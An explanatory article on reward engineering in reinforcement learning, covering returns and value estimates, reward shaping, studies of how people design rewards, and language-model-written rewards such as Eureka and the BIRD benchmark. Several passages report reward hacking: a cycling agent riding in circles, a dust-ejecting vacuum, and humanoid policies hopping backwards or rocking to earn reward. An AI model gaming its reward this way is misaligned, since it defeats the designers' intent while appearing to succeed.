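# Reward engineering and learning goals from unlabelled, reward-free experience in reinforcement learning

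## Agents, rewards, goals and recorded experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the consequences of its own actions. The program, called the agent, acts, observes what changed and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Programs have used this method to learn to play chess and Go better than any human, and companies use it in the later stages of training language models.

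Usually a person writes the rule that produces the reward, watches what the trained agent does, and rewrites the rule when the agent does the wrong thing. Researchers call this work reward engineering. One line of research tries to avoid it by having the agent learn from recordings of behaviour that carry no scores. Afterwards, a person tells the agent only which outcome to bring about.

### A robot, a cube and the basic terms

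Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cube off a table and hold it up. At each short time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation that ideally contains everything needed to predict what happens next. In the block-lifting example from SAPIEN, a robot simulator, the state includes the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, the position and orientation of the cube and of the hand, and the displacement between the cube and the hand. The agent responds with an *action*, which in this example is a target velocity for the joints and a torque for the fingers. The arm moves, possibly moving the cube, and the next step starts from the new state. The goal is to get the cube at least 2 centimetres above the table.

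The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In most current work π is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on until the attempt ends.

The *reward function* gives the agent a number at each step, which distinguishes lifting the cube from knocking it off the table. The cube-lifting task in robosuite, a software package of simulated robot tasks, comes with two reward functions. The sparse version gives 1 on every step when the cube is up and 0 otherwise. The dense version also gives separate amounts for bringing the hand near the cube and for grasping it. By default, the arm acts 20 times a second for 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. Because the reward arrives at every step, the agent earns more by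 holding the cube up, without a separate rule for holding it. Under the sparse version, an arm that lifts the cube after three seconds and keeps it up collects 940, while one that lifts it and immediately drops it collects almost nothing.

The agent's aim is to make the total reward as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the *return*:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

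Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 20 steps a second, a reward five seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one if γ = 0.99, and almost nothing if γ = 0.9.

A five-step recording, much coarser than a real one, is enough to show how the return is calculated. At step 0 the hand is above the cube and moves down. At step 1 it is around the cube and the fingers close. At step 2 it grips the cube and the arm rises. At steps 3 and 4 the cube is 3 centimetres up and the arm stays still. The sparse rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so with γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴, about 1.39. If the arm had wasted one step at the beginning, the cube would have been up only at step 4, and the return would have been 0.9⁴, about 0.66.

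A return describes one occasion. To choose between actions, the agent needs to know what would follow each of them on average, and this is the value Q:

Q(s, a) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a ]

Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. At step 2, the fingers are closed on the cube. If the cube slips out one time in four when the arm rises, Q for raising the arm is 0.75 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 1.28. Q for opening the fingers is 0, because too few steps remain to grip and lift again. An agent with the correct Q values for the best policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. In practice, it has to estimate these values from experience. Researchers call the learned estimate, usually a second neural network, the *critic*.

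### Whole trajectories or one step at a time

The most direct way to estimate Q is to wait until an attempt is over, add up the discounted rewards that really followed the action, and average over many attempts. Textbooks call this Monte Carlo estimation. *Temporal-difference learning* does not wait. After a single step it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state s′ and next action a′. On a small dataset the two methods can give quite different answers.

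A hypothetical dataset contains eight attempts to lift a cube, with a reward of 1 at the end if the cube is in the air and no discounting. In one attempt, the hand starts above the cube, lowers, grips it and drops it. The other seven start with the cube already gripped, and six of them succeed. Averaging whole trajectories gives lowering the hand and gripping a value of 0, because the only attempt that began that way failed. Temporal-difference learning gives it a value of 0.75, because it led to a grip, and six of the eight attempts with a grip succeeded. If the state description is complete, 0.75 is the better estimate, since it then makes no difference how the hand reached its grip. If the description leaves something out, such as a tendency for a hand coming from above to catch the cube by an edge, 0.75 may be too high.

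Temporal-difference learning can join pieces of different trajectories into a route that no single trajectory contains, which is useful when the recordings are disorganised. However, the critic learns partly from its own estimates, so an error in its estimate for one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

### Online and offline

An online agent gathers new experience while it learns, by repeatedly running its current policy and updating it. Many online algorithms also store experience from earlier versions of the policy and keep training on it as new data arrives. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset. Under the strict definition in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), another policy, possibly unknown, collects the data once, and the learner does not interact with the environment until training has finished.

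Their case for working offline is mostly practical. Trials on real robots are expensive, and trials in traffic or in a hospital are dangerous. Much of the progress in other areas of machine learning has also come from methods that improve with more data, and it is easier to collect a large dataset once than to collect a new one for every policy.

The weakness of offline learning is that the agent cannot test its value estimates by acting. If no recording contains a fast jerk of the arm, the critic's estimate of that action's value is only a guess. An online agent whose estimate is too high will try the jerk, drop the cube and correct the estimate. Offline training pushes the policy towards the overvalued action, but the agent never tries it, so the error goes uncorrected. Levine and colleagues treat this mismatch between the recorded behaviour and the new policy's behaviour, known as distributional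 shift, as one of the central difficulties of the field.

### Rewards, demonstrations and unlabelled trajectories

Experience can carry three different sorts of instruction. The table has the five-step recording as each sort of dataset would store it.

| Dataset | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| With rewards | (hand above cube, move down, **0**) → (hand around cube, close fingers, **0**) → (cube in grip, raise arm, **0**) → (cube at 3 cm, keep still, **1**) → (cube at 3 cm, keep still, **1**) |
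| Demonstration of a named task | **Task: lift the cube and hold it.** (hand above cube, move down) → (hand around cube, close fingers) → (cube in grip, raise arm) → (cube at 3 cm, keep still) → (cube at 3 cm, keep still) |
| Unlabelled trajectory | (hand above cube, move down) → (hand around cube, close fingers) → (cube in grip, raise arm) → (cube at 3 cm, keep still) → (cube at 3 cm, keep still) |

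A dataset with rewards does not have to contain good behaviour. Failed attempts are useful too, because a reward of zero marks them as failures. This is an advantage of using rewards. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, it is typically easier to see whether an output is good than to produce a good one.

A demonstration contains no rewards, but it comes with the name of the task and the assumption that its actions are a reasonably good way of doing it. Under that assumption, a policy can learn by copying the actions, a method called behaviour cloning.

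An unlabelled trajectory has no rewards, no task name and no assurance that the recorded behaviour was intended. It may show a cube rising and include the commands that raised it, but it doesn't show whether lifting the cube was the goal or an accident on the way to something else. In *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) write such a trajectory as (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T), recorded in a decision process that has states, actions and dynamics but no reward function.

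OGBench is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks for comparing algorithms, and some of its recordings resemble the running example. In these, a script repeatedly picks up a random block and puts it down somewhere else or on top of another block. At test time the agent must arrange the blocks to match a given target, which may require stacking or swapping them. Its policy takes the goal g as an additional input, π(a | s, g), and is therefore called a *goal-conditioned policy*. The benchmark also offers the same recordings with rewards, for which Park and colleagues fix one target arrangement and compute the corresponding reward for the recorded steps. A person can therefore fill in the missing reward column later, after deciding what the robot should do. Hindsight relabelling goes further and treats a state that the trajectory reached as if it had been the goal.

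Unlabelled data can come from skilled or aimless behaviour. The script behind OGBench's block recordings picks up and places blocks competently, although it chooses blocks and destinations at random and its movements contain some added noise. An arm moving aimlessly would produce equally unlabelled data, but would rarely lift a block. Unlabelled data also may or may not include actions. OGBench's recordings include them, but an ordinary video of a person lifting a block doesn't, so a learner with only the video would have to find out separately which commands lift a block.

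Researchers use related terms loosely. In the lecture *Self-Supervised Agents*, Eysenbach (2025) defines self-supervised reinforcement learning as learning policies, models or representations that help with later tasks, without rewards or demonstrations. This definition covers both learning from fixed recordings and learning by agents that explore for themselves. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) uses "unlabeled" for data that an agent gathers by exploring without receiving any reward.

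"Reward-free pretraining" has the same two meanings. In *DT-JEPA* (2026) it means training on stored trajectories from many tasks, whereas in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) it means letting an agent explore a simulated environment before it has a task. The difference matters because an exploring agent can collect data it is missing. Training can also use rewards after the reward-free stage. In *DT-JEPA* the pre-trained policy attempts the new task, and the method then selects the attempts with relatively high returns for fine-tuning.

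### The model to imitate, and the question

Much of the hope for unlabelled trajectories comes from the way language models learn. In pre-training, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, a model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. After "the robot lifted the", the next token in the text might be "cube", and training adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. Because the text needs no labels, developers can use trillions of tokens. The resulting model continues text well but is generally not suited to practical work such as answering questions. Developers therefore tune it, first on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, then on judgements of which answers are preferable. For mathematics and code, they also use reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that rewards correct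 answers.

Park and colleagues propose training agents to reach any state in the dataset from any other in as few steps as possible, as a counterpart to next-token prediction. The recordings would supply the training targets, as text does for language models, and a person would "prompt" the trained policy with a goal.

Whether a robot can learn from recorded experience without rewards depends on the answers to three questions. The first is what is wrong with writing rewards by hand. Eysenbach's reward code for a single pick-and-place task fills most of a slide, which shows how much work this takes, though long code can still be good code. The second is what replaces the reward, so that a robot arm can learn to lift a cube from data that contains no rewards. The third is what the replacement still needs from people. They have to make sure the data includes a cube being lifted, and they have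 to express what they want as a goal even when they care how the robot reaches it.

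## Why hand-built reward functions do not scale

The sparse reward for lifting a cube takes one line of code. The dense version also rewards reaching and grasping, and the designer has to decide how much. The designer wants these steps only as a means of lifting the cube. Most of the trouble with hand-built rewards comes from this gap between what earns the agent reward and what its designer wants.

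### Reward and fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the two things separate names. The *reward* is the number the agent learns from. The *fitness* is the score an outside judge gives to what the agent did. In their account the judge is evolution; in an engineering project it is the designer. Choosing a reward then becomes a search:

R* = argmax E[ F(A(R)) ], over all R in a set of candidate reward functions

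R is a candidate reward function, and A is the learning agent, including its algorithm and settings. When A learns from R in some environment, it produces a history A(R), which F turns into a fitness score. E averages this score over randomness and over the environments where the agent may have to work, and R* is the candidate with the highest average. Finding R* is the *reward design problem*. *RDA* (2026) uses a more recent version, in which F scores the finished policy by how well its behaviour matches an instruction, such as a text or a video.

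Because A appears in the formula, the best reward depends on the learner. An agent that instantly found the best policy for any reward could use the fitness as its reward. Real agents learn slowly, so some other reward may bring them to high fitness sooner.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated grid of 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the agent only for eating, which is the fitness measure itself, did very poorly. The best reward function gave 1.0 or 0.5 when the agent had just eaten, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. The 0.04 difference between the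 two hungry states was about the best size. Some other reward functions rewarded quenched thirst so heavily that the agent drank far more and ate too seldom.

Training on something other than the fitness can therefore be right, but the useful changes may be small and hard to guess. Singh and colleagues found theirs by exhaustive search, which was feasible because each reward function consisted of four numbers and the simulation took little compute.

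### The argument in four premises

The case against writing rewards by hand runs as follows:

1. A signal that marks only success is often too rare to learn from.
2. A denser substitute usually changes which behaviour earns the most.
3. People repair the substitute by trial and error, which is slow and unreliable.
4. They have to repeat this work for each new task.

If these premises are all true, human effort grows with the number of things an agent has to learn. The evidence is much better for some premises than for others.

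### How rare is success?

Suppose an agent has five actions to choose from and must get ten in a row right. Acting at random, it succeeds about once in 9.8 million attempts. Until then every reward is 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

Some tasks can be learned from a simple reward. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, notes that Google DeepMind's Go program learned from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end of the game. When a program plays against a copy of itself, one side wins however badly both play, so there is always something to learn from. For Dota, a video game between teams of five, OpenAI designed a reward with many parts and also tried training on wins and losses alone. With wins and losses alone, the program learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while partway through training, but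 it did learn. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, reused the food-and-water grid and found that every algorithm they offered could learn from a reward given only for being fed.

So the first premise depends on how often an unskilled agent succeeds by luck. In many robotics tasks, it almost never does. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses a robot's yes-or-no completion signal as its example of a reward that matches the designer's intent but is hard to learn from.

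### Paying for progress

The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for behaviour that seems likely to lead to success. Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal. Reaching the goal pays 3 and ends the attempt, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designer adds 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away from it. An agent that goes straight there collects

1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6.

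An agent that steps forward and back forever collects 1 on every other step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

The agent receives more reward for pacing than for reaching the goal, so the better it is at maximising reward, the less likely it is to reach the goal. This has happened in practice. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received reward for progress and rode in circles.

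Researchers use the terms *reward hacking* and *specification gaming* for such behaviour, in which the agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A standard example is a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust and so ejects dust to collect it again. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that these terms unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed formula.

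Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

(Here F is a bonus, not the fitness above.) Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that it is −2 at the start, −1 halfway and 0 at the goal. The first step forward gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step onto the goal gives a bonus of 1. A step back to the start gives 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. Going straight to the goal, where the reward is 3, has a return of 1.1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.7. Pacing back and forth gives 1.1 − 0.72 = 0.38 per round trip, and doing so forever has a discounted return of 0.38 / 0.19 = 2.0.

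| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 1 per step forward | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 2.0 |

The potential-based bonus raises both totals by exactly 2. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does next. Ng and colleagues used this to prove that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for tasks that run forever: the bonus preserves the whole ranking, from best to worst, of behaviours with the same distribution of starting states. A time limit can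 prevent full cancellation, because the discounted potential of the state the agent is in when time runs out remains in the total.

According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Ng and colleagues showed that no other kind of added reward preserves the set of optimal policies. Their proof makes a strong assumption about how the environment can move between states, so some other bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment.

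Under the theorem, the bonus preserves whatever the original reward made optimal, so it does not correct mistakes in that reward. The designer also has to choose the potential, and a bad choice can make learning very slow. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, for example, a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal is highest, on the agent's side, right against the wall. The best policy is still to walk around the wall, but the bonus rewards the agent for walking toward it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that, for common value-learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates. If those estimates start too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

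Dense rewards can therefore leave the optimal policy unchanged, but in practice they often change it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler, direct bonuses, which don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

The most detailed audit of published rewards concerns self-driving cars. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, mainly from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten of them closely, usually by writing to the researchers. They applied eight checks, where failing any of the first four points to a fault in the reward and failing any of the last four is only a warning.

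| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Does it tolerate too much risk? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- to 17-year-old |
| 4. Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases; one car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of a faster line |
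| 5. Does it leave out something that matters? | No count; an example is passenger comfort |
| 6. Does it count something twice? | No count; an example is penalising both collisions and repair costs |
| 7. Did its designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where researchers described their process |
| 8. Is the description of the problem complete? | Only 1 of 10 papers gave the full reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length |

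The shaping terms rewarded behaviours such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. These are usually signs of good driving, but they sometimes conflict with it. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight clearly used shaping. None of these eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one from Ng and colleagues.

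For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The seven reward functions that failed gave enough reward for the first half of the trip to outweigh the crash.

A third check is needed because a reward can rank these outcomes correctly and still encourage reckless driving. Muslimani and colleagues use a correctly ordered toy reward in which a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If the car crashes on a fraction q of its trips, setting out earns 10(1 − q) − 50q on average, which is above 0 whenever q is below one in six. A car that crashes on every seventh trip therefore earns more by driving than by staying parked. To lower the limit to one crash in 100,000 trips, the crash penalty would have to be about a million.

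By this method, even the strictest of the nine published rewards scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers do. The crash rates for human drivers are rough estimates, but the gap is so large that they could be far off without changing the conclusion. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

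Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is a million, it may learn never to leave the parking space. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a better policy or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Both approaches require the designer to specify the true value, which most of the papers Knox and colleagues reviewed did not do.

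### What trial and error produces

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had, like the driving researchers, used trial and error to design their latest reward. A reward designed this way has only been tried with the algorithm and settings used along the way, so it may be *overfitted* to them. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if some other reward does worse in the learning setup used for tuning but better on average across a wider range of setups.

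They tested for this in the food-and-water grid, where a reward function again consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. After discarding obviously wrong rewards, they had 5,196 left. They trained a simple value-learning algorithm, Q-learning, on each reward ten times per setup, varying either the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates) between setups. Then they ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. If the same rewards worked well in every setup, the rank correlation between setups would be near 1. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. A further test with 107 rewards and four different algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

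Averages over only ten runs are noisy, and noise alone pulls a correlation towards zero, so Booth and colleagues retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 more times. One reward gave −1 in three of the four states and 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. On the same task, this reward produced an average fitness over training of between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, and between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

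They then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could for this grid, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, though a course covering reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. On average, each participant tried 4.1 rewards. All but one used shaping, although the sparse reward would have worked.

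When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards made the right behaviour optimal, but only 47% still did so when food and water were in opposite corners. The rest failed to encode the intended task, even though the world had at most 36 squares. Usually, this was because participants scored each situation by how good it seemed, forgetting that the agent adds the scores up. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good, and gave the latter 0.3. Under this reward, the best thing the agent could do was stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 again and again.

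Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) had overfitted their rewards. This figure is weaker evidence, because they counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the final one by 20,000 fitness points over 5,000 training episodes under any one of three standard algorithms. That is four extra well-fed steps per 200-step episode, which is not a large margin. The 53% result is more worrying because it concerns what the rewards made optimal, regardless of how well any algorithm learned.

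Trial and error also becomes harder as a task gains requirements. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. They then added two requirements, first staying off lava 99% of the time and then not running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own penalty in the reward, and they trained one agent for every combination of seven penalty sizes. Many of the 7 agents trained with one requirement did well, as did 2 of the 49 trained with two. None of the 343 trained with three reached the goal efficiently while meeting all the requirements.

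Each added penalty multiplied the number of combinations in the grid by seven, while the number of good agents fell to zero. An expert would search more selectively than a grid search does. Roy and colleagues instead state the requirements directly, as limits on how often something may happen. The algorithm raises a penalty while the agent is breaking the corresponding limit and lowers it once the agent complies. This removes the need to guess weights, although someone still has to write code that detects each kind of behaviour.

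People can also check a reward before training on it. Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to rank sample behaviours, then score how well the reward's ranking agrees with the person's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The 11 practitioners in their study were 41% more successful at choosing a reward that trained a good agent when they had this score. They chose between existing rewards, so the study does not show how much the score helps someone write a new one.

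### The next task

Mathewson argues that if every new environment needs a new hand-written reward, reinforcement learning will not work in the real world, where nobody has programmed a score. The argument rests on individual cases, such as Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. Its designers first rewarded it for progress around the track. Against a fast opponent, it learned to follow closely and collect that reward without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking, which is of no use for a different task such as folding laundry.

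This premise has the least direct evidence of the four. None of these studies followed a team through a series of tasks and measured whether designing rewards got easier. Some of the work certainly carries over. A reward based on winning and losing is adequate for any board game, and researchers routinely reuse the rewards that come with standard benchmarks. Language models can now also write and revise reward code, as in the Eureka system.

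Reusing a reward is also risky, because even a widely used one may be wrong. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, comes with rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two scripted policies that earned rewards comparable to those of the high-scoring trained agents. One hopped while facing backwards, and the other rocked on the spot. For driving, the right reward also varies from place to place. Knox and colleagues note that passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in it, and that their values differ by region.

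The argument that hand-built reward functions do not scale is most convincing for a general-purpose robot, which would need rewards for thousands of household tasks with little in common. For a company that wants one machine to do one job for ten years, spending a few months on the reward function may be reasonable.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) accepts that people write bad rewards but keeps the reward-based approach. It proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, taking into account which situations the designer had in mind, instead of following it literally.

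Their example is a robot whose designer expects it to meet only dirt, grass and a target. She writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which the reward does not penalise, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight through it. The missing penalty is no evidence that lava is safe, because the designer's test environment had no lava and she would have seen the same behaviour with or without a penalty.

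Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a probability model. They assume that the designer is more likely to write a reward w̃ if it produces behaviour that is good by her true reward w* in the training environment M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃ )

β represents how competent the designer is. If β is 0, the reward she wrote carries no information. The higher β is, the more strongly the robot assumes that her reward works well where she tested it. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

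Suppose the robot starts with a 90% belief that lava is harmless and a 10% belief that crossing it reduces the reward by 10. The training environment had no lava, so the designer was equally likely to write the same reward whether or not lava is harmful, and the robot's beliefs don't change. A short route across the lava is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −2 if it is not, while a detour is worth 6 in both cases. The short route is worth 7 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot plan for the worst case among the plausible rewards. The worst case is −2 for the short route and 6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

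They tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot using the method entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of the ground. Both robots did worse when the reward was based on a classifier that had only learned to recognise the three familiar terrains. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the robot that took the reward literally. The other robot had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which was harder because those labels are not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

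The same caution that makes the robot avoid lava also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that was absent from training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such things. Their method also requires solving a planning problem during inference, which takes a lot of computation in a complicated world, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure.

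The results from Booth and colleagues only partly support the assumption that the designer is nearly competent and makes random slips. Many participants wrote rewards that were right for the easy layout and wrong for the hard one, a kind of mistake that inverse reward design can allow for. But 17% got even the easy layout wrong, and most participants scored situations one at a time in the same mistaken way. Inferring the designer's goal from such a reward would give the wrong answer if the mistakes were treated as random slips. The method also doesn't reduce the work, because someone still has to write a reward for each task, and it has to be roughly right where they tested it.

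## Rewards written by models and simple success signals

Language models can now write reward code, and a computer can train an agent on each version to find out which works. Other models score a robot's progress from video, without any reward code. In some tasks, an agent with enough simulated practice can even learn from a simple test of success. The case against hand-built rewards depends on people having to build them. If these methods work broadly, the sensible response to bad rewards is to produce rewards automatically, and there is less reason to learn without them.

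### One round of the automated loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed the trial and error to GPT-4. The language model receives a written description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, minus any reward that came with it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes one round of Eureka on a simulated task in which a robot arm has to press a button:

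1. The language model writes eight reward functions as short Python programs. All eight run without errors.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each reward for a million simulation steps.
3. The benchmark's own success test scores each policy. The best one succeeds 89% of the time and the worst never does.
4. Eureka keeps the reward that produced the best policy and drops the other seven.
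5. The language model sees how each part of the winning reward, such as the parts for reaching and pressing, changed during training. It uses this record to revise the reward.

The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same information, so an engineer who asked for only one could have received the 89% version or the useless one. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in small grid worlds in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. In a world with lava to avoid, agents trained on a single model-written reward succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for agents that had only the sparse reward. The two recurring faults were bonuses that accumulated without the agent finishing the task and code that misread the environment's data.

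Wang and colleagues then ran short training trials and told the language model which faults the results suggested. On a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2.3% with no added reward and 97.6% with the revised reward. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the model a list of common faults rather than from diagnosing faults in the trials. When the first request already contained that list, later corrections produced no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons.

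Eureka guards against bad samples by generating and testing many candidate rewards. In the original experiments, each task got five separate searches, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 400 training runs. Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 24 of 29 tasks. The comparison favours Eureka a little because Eureka selected its rewards using the same score that was used to compare them with the human rewards, but it also favours the human rewards because researchers had tuned the training settings to suit them.

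A person still had to write that score, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function, F. Eureka cannot run without it. For 20 of the 29 tasks, F is a yes-or-no success test, so on those tasks Eureka automates the step from a sparse reward to a dense one.

Ma and colleagues also accept that F may not capture what people want. To guide the search in one experiment, they replaced F with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting runner with videos of the original Eureka runner, and a large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it was slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

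### Fourteen methods on one benchmark

Researchers have tested Eureka's many variants on different tasks, with different language models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the BIRD benchmark in October 2026, which expresses 14 published methods as settings of one shared program. The paper compared six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks: ten tabletop tasks for a robot arm, five simple control tasks, four tasks in which a robot assists a patient, and walking and crawling for a humanoid. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five methods trained 40 policies in each search, and the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

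REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and recombines them, did best overall. Only RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. RDA is the only one of the six methods that never uses the benchmark's score. It shows frames from each attempt to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and asks how fully the robot completed the task.

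The BIRD team then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most of its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work.

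The other 26 included tips on reward engineering, a breakdown of the task into subtasks, and larger populations of surviving rewards. These choices showed no clear benefit, though with nine tasks and five runs of each, the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Still, a team that adopts one of these choices because it worked in another paper has little reason to expect the same gain.

ERA-U, a method that combines simple choices, clearly outperformed RDA across the full set of tasks. It came from testing 24 configurations on four tasks, starting from RDA. ERA-U also ranked above most of the methods that use the benchmark's score, which is encouraging for automation because ERA-U relies only on a model's assessment of the video. A second version that ranks candidates by the benchmark's own measure came first overall.

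The searches did not rediscover the human-written rewards for these tasks. On the ten tabletop tasks, the team measured how far each round's best reward was from the human one, ignoring differences that cannot affect the best policy. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 method-task combinations and rose in 10. Closeness to the human reward also didn't predict success.

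The searches also replace human effort with a lot of computing. A search on a humanoid task took about 24 hours on average on an H200, a high-end AI processor. That costs little compared with an engineer's salary for a month, but it depends on having a simulator. Training 40 policies from scratch on a physical robot would be much harder.

### High scores and strange behaviour

Two members of the BIRD team watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated every clip for completion (whether the robot did the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). Nine of the 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the *reference reward*, the reward that comes with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the walkers and crawlers among them flailed.

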